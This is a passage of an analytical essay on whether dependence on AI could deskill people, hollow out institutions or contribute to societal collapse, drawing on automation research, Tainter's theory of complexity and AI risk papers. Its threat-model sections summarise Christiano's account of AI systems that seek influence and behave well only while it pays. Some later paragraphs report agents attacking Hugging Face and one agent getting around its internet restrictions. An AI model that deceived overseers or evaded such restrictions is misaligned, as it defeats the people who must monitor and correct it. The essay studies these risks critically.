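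Watching a machine is also hard in itself. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. In one plant she knew of, operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present.

She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give people the least practice. Total damage can still fall, even if the rarer accidents are worse. If a manual plant has ten accidents a year that each do 1 unit of damage, and an automated one has an accident every five years that does 20, automation reduces the average yearly damage from 10 units to 4. The danger is greater when a single failure can do damage that nobody can repair.

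Bainbridge also observed that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned by running them by hand, and that later operators would not have this experience. Many of the doctors and programmers who now check AI's work also learned their jobs before AI was available. Studies of experienced staff may therefore underestimate the problem, which could become serious only when those staff retire.

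### Can books and AI tutors replace practice?

Modern knowledge is much harder to lose than Linear B. Libraries and computers around the world hold copies of textbooks, manuals and code, so no single fire could destroy them all. But written knowledge is different from practised skill. Bainbridge argues that people who learn theory in a classroom without practical exercises understand and remember little of it. A manual for surgeons would help a country rebuild its medical schools much more than it would help a patient who needs an operation tonight. Written records should therefore make recovery far quicker than it was in post-Roman Britain, but do little to reduce the harm in the first days of a failure.

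AI can also teach, but the results depend heavily on how people use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about a thousand secondary-school students. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered them by 17% on a later exam taken without it. Liu and colleagues note that a version designed to guide students partly prevented this loss. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), earlier research shows that guided help can prevent such losses but has not yet shown that it makes people more skilled than they would be without AI.

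Other studies are more encouraging. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes another trial, in which 968 people practised empathic communication while AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a large gain. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a trial by Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) in which AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class, though the trial did not compare AI tutoring with practising alone. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures, but the study included only six people.

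AI seems to teach best when the learner does the work and the AI comments on it. Many people won't use it that way, especially with a deadline. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, 61% of the participants who had AI mainly asked it for answers. An AI tutor also can't help during a failure unless it runs on a system that still works.

### How pilots keep their manual skills

Airline pilots fly by hand for only a small part of most flights, but they have to be ready to take over. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew never recovered control. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the two pilots at the controls had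 received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

American airlines have ways to find out before an emergency whether their pilots can still fly. Rules now require airline pilots to practise stalls and unreliable speed readings in a simulator, where mistakes endanger no one. Pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, either in an aircraft or in an approved simulator. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable.

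Practice at the controls alone is not enough. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. AI mostly takes over mental work, so a programmer or doctor would need to practise diagnosing problems as well as carrying out routine steps. Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about, so training should also teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems.

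Hospitals could ask endoscopists to do some examinations without AI, but they would then find polyps in fewer patients. At the detection rates of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, the difference would be about eight patients in every 100 examined. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recorded examinations instead, as pilots do with simulators.

Such practice takes paid time and brings little visible benefit until something fails. Aviation regulators make every airline pay for its pilots' practice, so no airline can undercut its rivals by skipping it. Most employers that use AI face no such rule.

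## Can AI weaken institutions that still appear to work?

Simulator rules protect pilots' skills only as long as the regulator can tell a good pilot from a bad one. If its inspectors lost that ability, the regulator could keep issuing licences for years before a crash revealed the problem. This kind of decay is hard to see because the offices, titles and paperwork survive, as they did in late Roman regiments that had few real soldiers.

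### How decay stays hidden

Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt used a simple automated calculation, not AI, to look for people who had claimed too much. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six therefore seemed to have been earning while on benefits, and received a demand for repayment. The department sent letters, collected money and answered complaints, much as a working department would. A tribunal member ruled in 2017 that the method was unlawful, but the department neither appealed nor stopped using it. The government eventually withdrew about 470,000 of the debts.

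The number of successful appeals is a poor guide to how many decisions are wrong. Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year and gets 800 wrong. One in ten of the people affected by these errors appeals and wins, so the office corrects 80 decisions. It then switches to an AI system that gets 1,600 wrong. The system gives no reasons, so people find it harder to see what to challenge, and only one in twenty of those affected appeals and wins. The office still corrects 80 decisions a year, and its backlog has probably shrunk because the system is fast.

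KFF, a research organisation, studied private insurers that run plans under Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. In 2023, patients appealed only about 12% of these insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance, and the insurers reversed about 82% of those appealed. The error rate among all refusals was presumably lower, because patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. KFF's figures also do not show which refusals involved AI.

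Growing backlogs and falling public trust are not good evidence on their own that AI is weakening an institution, because both have too many other causes. The backlog of the Crown Court in England and Wales roughly doubled between 2019 and 2025, to nearly 80,000 cases, largely because of the pandemic and shortages of lawyers and court time. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, notes that polls show trust in institutions falling year after year. But Americans' confidence in higher education, as measured by Gallup, fell from 57% in 2015 to 36% in 2023, mostly before students had chatbots, and then rose to 42% in 2025 as students' use of AI spread.

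A better test is to have competent people decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the original decisions. This measures errors directly, including those in decisions nobody appealed. It also shows whether the institution still has people who can judge the work. Some benefit agencies check samples of their payments this way, but courts and universities seldom do anything similar.

### Are institutions losing their expertise?

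In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2026) make the strongest claim that AI causes institutions to decay. The two Boston University law professors call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue that AI erodes expertise, cuts short decision-making and isolates people from one another. Introducing an interview with them in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, Hendrix (2026) notes that the harm need not come from misuse, which would make it a structural risk.

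Their argument about expertise goes beyond the skills individual workers lose. When AI seems good enough, tight budgets encourage managers to replace people with it. The institution then also loses the experienced employees' teaching of successors, who adapt the knowledge to new conditions. When the AI is wrong, someone else has to find and fix the mistake.

Courts have had to correct many such mistakes. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, usually citations of nonexistent cases. It contained more than 600 decisions by the end of 2025. Most of the offenders were lawyers or people representing themselves, but in July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew their own rulings because of serious errors. They later told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that an intern had used ChatGPT on one ruling and a law clerk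 had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on the other.

Lawyers in those two cases noticed the errors, so the courts' ordinary safeguards worked. Six hundred decisions are very few compared with the millions of cases that courts handle. But the database can include only the errors that someone caught, and opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look for them. In many debt and eviction cases, the defendant has no lawyer or never appears, so an invented citation could easily go unnoticed.

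Unlike a court case, peer review has no opposing lawyer to check what is submitted. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, and classed 21% of them as entirely AI-generated. Papers were still receiving reviews and scores, so the process would have looked healthy to anyone counting reviews. The software cannot tell whether a reviewer read the paper and then asked AI to write up some notes, and Pangram has a commercial interest in the problem. Even so, this supports Hartzog and Silbey's argument better than the court cases do, because the conference relied on each reviewer's own judgement and may often not have received it.

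The Australian government had a similar problem with a report on automated penalties for welfare recipients, which it had bought from the consulting firm Deloitte for A$440,000. Deloitte had used AI to help produce the report, which contained invented references. The government had already accepted and published it when Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, spotted the mistakes. Deloitte refunded part of the fee in 2025.

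These cases show that institutions pass on AI's errors, but not that their staff can no longer recognise those errors. The judges' offices and the department may simply have failed to check the AI's output. More time and stricter rules would fix that, whereas an institution that had lost its experts would need years to train new ones.

### Who makes the decision?

Hartzog and Silbey also argue that institutions hand moral choices to AI developers without noticing. When an AI filter decides which medical bills an insurer pays, a patient may learn only that her costs have gone up. She cannot see the rule, so she cannot argue that it is unfair or should not apply to her. The institution also loses employees who might refuse to follow a bad rule. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disobeyed instructions by not passing on a warning of American missiles. The warning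 proved to be a false alarm.

A recent American case fits this argument well. In June 2025 ProPublica reported on an AI tool that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had used to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. A software engineer with no experience of health care or government wrote the tool. It read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and marked more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only $35,000. By the time of the report, the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the marked contracts, but it said employees reviewed them first.

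However, the administration had decided to make deep cuts before anyone wrote the tool. Governments have also hidden bad rules inside much simpler software, as Robodebt shows. Hartzog and Silbey cite a Dutch system that wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, which also predates today's chatbots. The common problem was that people could not get reasons or an effective appeal, both of which the law can require.

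Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, whom Hartzog and Silbey quote, propose three conditions for using AI in a bureaucracy. Specific people must remain accountable, staff must be able to check that the system works, and AI must not make the bureaucracy less legitimate or worse at looking after what it is responsible for. Hartzog and Silbey reply that pressure to save money and time will defeat these conditions. The veterans' contracts support their reply, but the two withdrawn rulings support Schmitz and Bryson, because a named judge had to answer for each.

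### Do people stop working together?

The evidence that AI isolates people is the weakest. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI replaces conversations with colleagues, and that agreeable chatbots leave people less able to handle disagreement. They cite a 2025 survey about "workslop", AI-generated work so poor that it creates more work for the recipient. Among recipients, 54% thought the sender less creative and 42% less trustworthy. But people also think less of colleagues who send them bad work done without AI, and the survey did not compare the two. One of the organisations behind the survey, BetterUp, sells workplace coaching.

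Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) found more mixed effects in an experiment with 776 employees of the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. They randomly assigned people to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. An employer could take that as a reason to use fewer teams, which is what Hartzog and Silbey fear. But people who used AI reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety, and technical and commercial staff who used it produced ideas less confined to their own specialities. The exercise lasted a day, so it cannot show what happens to trust between colleagues over several years.

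### Slow failures that end in a breakdown

Courts or journals can decay without threatening a whole society. Three accounts of how AI could gradually threaten one are easy to confuse, although their predictions differ.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. For example, a police force can measure reported crime more easily than safety. A powerful system told to reduce reported crime might discourage victims from reporting it, so the figures would improve while the streets grew more dangerous. As more institutions worked this way, people would gradually lose the ability to notice what had gone wrong and correct it.

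Christiano also fears that training will produce some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such systems would behave well as long as doing so gained them more influence. Society might eventually depend on so much automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then make a few systems misbehave, which would push others into conditions they had not been trained for and make them fail too. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. It resembles a cascade of outages, except that some of the systems would no longer have a reason to cooperate with people.

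Christiano's account is therefore only partly structural. The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments that the wording hid the outcome, in which AI systems control the armed forces and humanity cannot fight back. Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the end state. He also wrote that the period in which people slowly lose control might look brief to an outsider, and that his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe.

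In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that many smaller harms from AI could add up and weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The collapse she describes could happen even if no AI system sought influence. In her imagined world of 2040, AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For example, distrustful citizens are less likely to believe a government that warns them about an attack.

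This is the closest of the three to Tainter's theory, and it has a similar weakness. Kasirzadeh says there is a critical threshold but leaves others to locate it, so no one could tell from her account whether a society was close to it. She expects partial recoveries along the way, which would make the trend even harder to see. The ancient cases also give little support for permanent collapse, since even in Greece people eventually built new states.

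### How a state can grow stronger while its people lose power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a failure that can happen without anything breaking down. It argues that people influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but that institutions also serve people because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of output goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

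If AI did most of the work people do now, a government could get its revenue from AI companies and keep order with automated surveillance and weapons. It would then have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. This could happen without anyone planning it. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to faster competitors, and states would face the same pressure from their rivals, as did the competing states that Tainter calls peer polities.

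An ancient state needed its people's support and could collapse without it, which set a crude limit on how badly it could treat them. Kulveit and colleagues similarly observe that past systems eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A state run mostly by AI could survive without its people's support, so they could no longer make it collapse by withdrawing that support.

Falling output would then give no warning, as an invented economy shows.

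| Stage | Total output | Labour's share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Early automation | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Later automation | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| Near-full automation | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |

At the third stage the economy is four times its original size and total wages are a third higher, so the usual statistics would please a government. But if the government taxes all income at the same rate, wages' share of its revenue has fallen from 60% to 20%. A general strike that would once have ruined it might now only cost it money. Total wages don't fall until the last stage, when workers provide 5% of the revenue and have little power to demand a remedy.

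Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people may be richer than before, perhaps because they own shares or receive state payments, but they decide less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. To detect the change early, they propose measuring AI's share of output separately from labour's and capital's, along with the share of major business decisions that AI makes.

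*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines Kasirzadeh's account and this one under the heading "gradual loss of control", but the two should be kept apart because they call for different remedies. Backups and spare capacity would help a society survive Kasirzadeh's final shock. They would do nothing to stop disempowerment, and might make it harder to reverse, because a more reliable automated state would depend less on people.

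### Would people really lose their hold?

One objection to gradual disempowerment is that governments have reasons to treat people well even when they don't need them. Pensioners in rich countries receive a great deal of public money although few work, partly because they vote and partly because younger people expect to grow old. Constitutions, courts and moral beliefs also restrain governments. But all these protections developed in states that needed most of their people, so their existence does not show that they would last if that need disappeared.

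Oil-funded states, which Kulveit and colleagues cite as governments that depend less on their citizens, offer a partial test. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) reanalysed the data and found that oil had made a move to democracy less likely since about 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. This suggests that existing institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue, while countries without them may find it harder to build them later. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so they are a milder test than the case Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

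Another reply is that the law could give everyone a share in the wealth AI produces. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. This supports the paper's warning that redistribution moves the problem instead of solving it, because people who live on the payments depend on the government to keep making them. But Alaskans could still vote, and the dividend has continued. The paper also warns that limits on AI would be costly and that companies and countries would try to avoid them, so it presents them mainly as stopgaps.

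AI could also strengthen weak institutions. Hartzog and Silbey admit that many were fragile and ineffective before AI arrived. ICLR, the conference with the suspect reviews, had tested a more careful use of AI a year earlier. James Zou and colleagues used it to point out vague or mistaken remarks in more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, and let the reviewers decide what to change. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, and judges who did not know which versions were revised found the revised ones more informative. This is direct evidence that AI can support expert judgement when the experts stay responsible for it. We can infer little from it about whether people would keep political power if AI replaced most of their work.

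Shulman makes a more general argument of this kind against Christiano. He expects a long period of partial failure to be unstable. If AI systems mostly do what people want, people will quickly use them to build better ones and to undo damage such as manipulative social media. If people have already lost the power to do that, they will soon lose nearly all control. Institutions can react quickly to a problem they can see. In July 2025, for example, the US National Institutes of Health limited scientists to six grant applications a year, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round and officials suspected that applicants were using AI to write them. Disempowerment would be harder to correct, because the people best placed to stop it might be profiting from it.

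So far there is little sign that states have stopped needing people. The US federal government still gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, most of it from wages. By some measures, labour's share of American output has fallen by several percentage points since 2000, but much of that fall came before modern AI.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. AI depends on chip factories, power stations, and courts that enforce contracts. If institutions decayed badly enough to disrupt these, AI systems might stop improving or stop working. The society would then be in danger of collapse, but its government would once again need human workers and soldiers.

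## Does AI make complexity cheaper or add to its cost?

In Tainter's theory, a society weakens as each addition to its organisation takes more resources and achieves less. AI could delay this by processing claims, writing software and doing research for less money, which would let a society support more organisation before further additions stop being worth the resources. It could also bring that point sooner by giving people more to check, power and regulate.

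Suppose, as in the invented example earlier, that the benefits of complexity at level *x* are 4*x* − 0.01*x*², but that each unit of complexity now costs *p* instead of 1. The net benefit is then 4*x* − 0.01*x*² − *px*.

| Cost per unit (*p*) | Level with the most left over | Amount left over there | Level at which nothing is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 125 | 156 | 250 |
| 1 | 150 | 225 | 300 |
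| 0.5 | 175 | 306 | 350 |

Cheaper complexity makes a society safer only if it keeps some of the savings in reserve. Suppose a society at complexity level 300 gets benefits of 300 and each unit of complexity costs 1, so it has no reserve. If AI halves the cost of each unit, the society has 150 to spare. But if it then expands to level 350, its benefits fall to 175, which is also what its complexity now costs, and it has no reserve again.

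### How fast is the price of AI falling?

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running language models on science, mathematics and programming tests. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better methods and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

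However, running the best models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because newer models were larger and generated more text while reasoning. About half of the improvement in scores on the science test was associated with higher spending. A benefits office that needs only the performance of last year's best models can therefore save a great deal, while a laboratory that always wants the best model will pay more.

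Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. In their best example, reported in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents per doctoral-level science question, and less than eighteen months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same accuracy for 0.04 cents. The estimate assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest adequate model, which they rarely do. Developers may also train models specifically for these tests.

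Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared the published prices of models of every quality and found a much slower fall. For a given quality, the price per token (a word or part of a word) fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall after January 2026. Customers may pay less than the published price, though. Fortune (2026) reports that among businesses on the spending platform Ramp, the effective price fell by 38% at OpenAI and 22% at Anthropic in the weeks after 1 August.

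The price of a finished task also depends on how many tokens a model uses, and Zhu's data cannot show whether that price rose or fell. One form of the index rises by about 36% a year and another falls by about 38%, and both margins of error include zero change. Zhu had only one set of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. The revised paper withdraws the per-task result reported in the paper's first version. The revised paper also does not contradict Epoch's estimate, because it covers only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of the cheapest.

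Failed attempts can cost more than successful ones. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used an average of $101 of computing on each task it solved and $664 on each task it failed. Including the failures, the average cost per solved task was $838. The cheapest model cost $19 per solved task, though it may have solved only easier tasks. Short answers have clearly become much cheaper, but nobody has yet shown the same for long pieces of work.

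### Has AI made research cheaper?

Research is a demanding test, because sustaining progress was taking more and more effort long before AI could help. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, but they don't have to search the argument for errors. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain mistakes.

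Other kinds of research have no equivalent of Lean. In a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents did all the engineering needed to investigate the questions in two unpublished papers, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

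This difference extends beyond research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds the largest gains in structured work whose results are easy to monitor, such as 14–15% in customer support and 26% in software development, and smaller gains in work that needs deeper reasoning. AI lowers the cost of complexity most where results are easy to check, and saves less where an expert has to spend time checking them.

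### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

In June 2025 the technology chief of a software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers through its records. It counted their pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they are accepted.

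By April 2026, the average developer was making 2.09 times as many changes as in early 2025. The total number of changes had grown 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold, leaving about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that automated reviewers covered rose from 19% to 84%.

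Monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Spending per change rose more than tenfold, to about $19, which is still little compared with an engineer's wages. The demand on reviewers' attention is harder to judge. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes, which suggests that the lighter review caused no sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that this measure doesn't cover service failures or code that later proves hard to maintain. An AI reviewer may also miss errors it shares with the AI that wrote the code.

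The company was unusually keen on AI and placed no limit on its use, so other companies would probably gain less. The tools also weren't assigned at random, and the researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI raised a developer's output 1.46-fold.

Evidence from public software projects is more mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations working on AI, people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes about 8 percentage points less often. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain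 it.

More code also does not mean a proportional increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers and found that the newest AI tools had raised coding activity by 180%, while the number of projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%. In four app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not.

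They attribute the gap to the steps that people still have to do. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI can replace human effort, is only 0.25. If AI work *A* and human work *H* matter equally, that elasticity gives an output of

*Y* = [(*A*<sup>−3</sup> + *H*<sup>−3</sup>)/2]<sup>−1/3</sup>

When AI work and human work are both set at 1, output is 1. If AI work rises by 180%, to 2.8, and human work stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would then raise output by no more than 26%. Giving the two equal weight is an assumption, but any similar formula limits output in this way until AI takes over the remaining steps or more people do them.

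A 30% rise in releases is still a gain if the releases are worth having, though AI may not account for all such growth. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) reports that new software packages are now updated about 13 times in their first year, compared with 6 for those created in 2014, but the increase had begun by 2019.

### Who pays for the electricity?

The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres, not just those that run AI, used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's total, and expected their use to more than double by 2030. The burden is small globally but can be heavy in some regions. In the market that serves thirteen eastern and midwestern American states, the independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost of securing power for 2025–26 to demand from data centres. Electricity customers there share that cost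 whether or not they use AI.

Investment is rising even as individual answers get cheaper. According to Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*, Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to invest $195–205 billion in 2026, about twice what it spent in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of the Google AI chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The cost of training the most advanced language models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

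High investment alone doesn't mean returns are falling. Railways and power grids were also expensive but repaid their cost many times over. Investment in AI becomes a burden in Tainter's sense if societies have to keep paying for it after the benefits level off, and it is too early to know whether that will happen.

### Does cheaper administration produce more of it?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheaper power. The same may happen in administration. Suppose a town receives 100 objections a year to building plans. A resident needs five hours to write one and an official needs one hour to read it, so the objections take 600 hours. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour and the number of objections rises to 600, each objection takes an hour and a half instead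 of six hours, but the total rises to 900 hours. Officials spend 600 of those hours reading, up from 100.

Paperwork and caseloads have grown with older technology. At one American medical centre, the typical outpatient note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. Doctors typed less than a third of the 2018 text themselves and copied the rest or took it from templates, though billing rules also encouraged longer notes. Automation increased the caseload of Australia's Robodebt welfare debt scheme from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

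AI shows signs of the same pattern. In 2025 LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 job applications a minute, 45% more than a year earlier, though a weak job market may also have contributed. The US National Institutes of Health capped grant applications in response to the same kind of pressure. In January 2026 the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because they were receiving so many worthless reports, many written with AI.

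Governing AI also requires new administration. The European Union's AI Act has 113 articles and requires every member state to appoint authorities to enforce it. But these are scattered examples, and nobody has measured whether AI has increased the total amount of administration. Some of the extra filings are valuable, because people who could never afford a lawyer can now challenge a decision. Officials can also use AI to read the filings, which may keep their workload down or may lead each side to send the other more text.

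Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025), in *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, argue that computing generally makes societies more complex because it helps people organise more efficiently, and people use the savings to organise more. The argument is plausible, but their review of fifteen articles is weak evidence for it. They deliberately excluded articles that accepted economic growth or present-day computing as a starting point, so their sample was unlikely to contain strong evidence against the argument.

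### Why rivals cannot simplify alone

Even a government that saw its returns falling might be unable to cut back. Suppose two neighbouring states each spend 30 a year on their armies. If both cut to 10, each saves 20 and neither is weaker than the other. If only one cuts, it saves 20 but risks losing a province worth 40. Both therefore keep spending 30, and if one raises its spending, the other has to follow.

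Tainter argues that such neighbours, which he calls peer polities, tend to collapse together. His main example is the Maya cities of the southern lowlands, which competed in war and monument building for centuries and mostly fell within about a hundred years of one another. Drought could also explain the timing, since it would have affected many of them at once. He believed the modern world had become a single system of this kind. He argued that any future collapse would have to be global, because a country whose government was failing would be absorbed by a neighbour, rescued by a stronger power or forced to tax its people more heavily. Somalia is a counterexample, because no neighbour took it over after its government fell.

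AI developers face similar pressure. Safety testing and security take time and money, and a company that accepts the delay alone may lose customers to one that does not. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change fits Tainter's claim that competitors cannot hold back alone, although pausing is not the same as simplifying.

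Events later that year count partly against it, because companies in a close race evidently can hold back for a while, at least after a serious failure. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused other training and tool use by its most capable models and shelved a release planned for October. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

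But these pauses were limited, and OpenAI said it would resume training after the September pause only with additional safeguards, which means paying for more monitoring. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry-wide agreement on pace and international cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. A call for coordination is a sign that companies doubt they can slow down for long on their own.

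A government could solve the companies' problem by making the same rules for all of them, but no government can do this for rival states. The economist Servaas Storm argues that the United States bet heavily on its own AI companies because it felt it could not risk losing a race with China. Rival states have sometimes cut back together. In 1922 five naval powers, including Britain, the United States and Japan, agreed to limit their battleships and scrapped many they had built or begun. The limits lasted until 1936, although the powers competed in smaller warships instead. It helped that battleships, unlike AI research, are large and easy to count.

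### Can a society simplify on purpose?

Tainter's best example of a state that simplified and survived is the Byzantine Empire, the eastern half of the Roman Empire in its later centuries. In the 630s and 640s Arab armies conquered Syria and Egypt, the empire's richest provinces, and it could no longer afford its army. Tainter follows the historian Warren Treadgold, who argues that around 660 the emperor Constans II replaced much of the soldiers' pay with land. The soldiers could then largely support themselves and defend the districts where they lived, so the government needed to collect and distribute less money. Cities shrank, coins became scarce and fewer people received an education, but the state survived and later expanded again.

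Historians disagree about much of this. John Haldon finds no good evidence of a general grant of land at that time, and thinks the new military districts developed gradually. In his account, the government kept firm control of taxation and supplied its soldiers partly in food and equipment instead of coins. On this view, the empire survived because an important part of its old organisation still worked, and not simply because it had simplified. Even if Treadgold is right, the emperors simplified only after losing the provinces that had paid for the old system, too late to avoid a crisis.

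Modern governments sometimes remove an institution without a disaster forcing them to. At the end of 1984, the United States abolished its Civil Aeronautics Board, which had decided where airlines could fly and what they could charge. Airlines and passengers could manage without it because competition determined routes and fares instead. The agency that regulates aviation safety remained.

Societies that depend on computers may find it harder to simplify. Girard and colleagues describe a ratchet effect, in which people organise so much around a technology that they cannot easily give it up. For instance, someone can live without a smartphone only while banks and government offices still offer another way to contact them. Girard and colleagues think simplification is more likely to succeed if it starts with users and small groups instead of governments. But the first people to try would face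 the greatest inconvenience, much like a state that disarms alone.

AI can also make simplification easier. Stanford researchers used a language model to search San Francisco's laws for every report that city departments were required to write. They found several hundred, and in 2025 the city attorney proposed dropping or trimming many of them. The search would have taken city staff a very long time, but elected officials still had to decide which reports the city could do without.

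## Do the ancient cases transfer to an AI-dependent society?

*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations across different elements, whether or not the elements resemble one another. Societies that relied on palace granaries can therefore still be compared with those that rely on data centres, even though a granary and a data centre have almost nothing in common. But comparing chips to tin proves little unless losing a chip supplier would weaken a modern state in the way that losing a tin supplier weakened an ancient one.

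### What an argument from analogy needs

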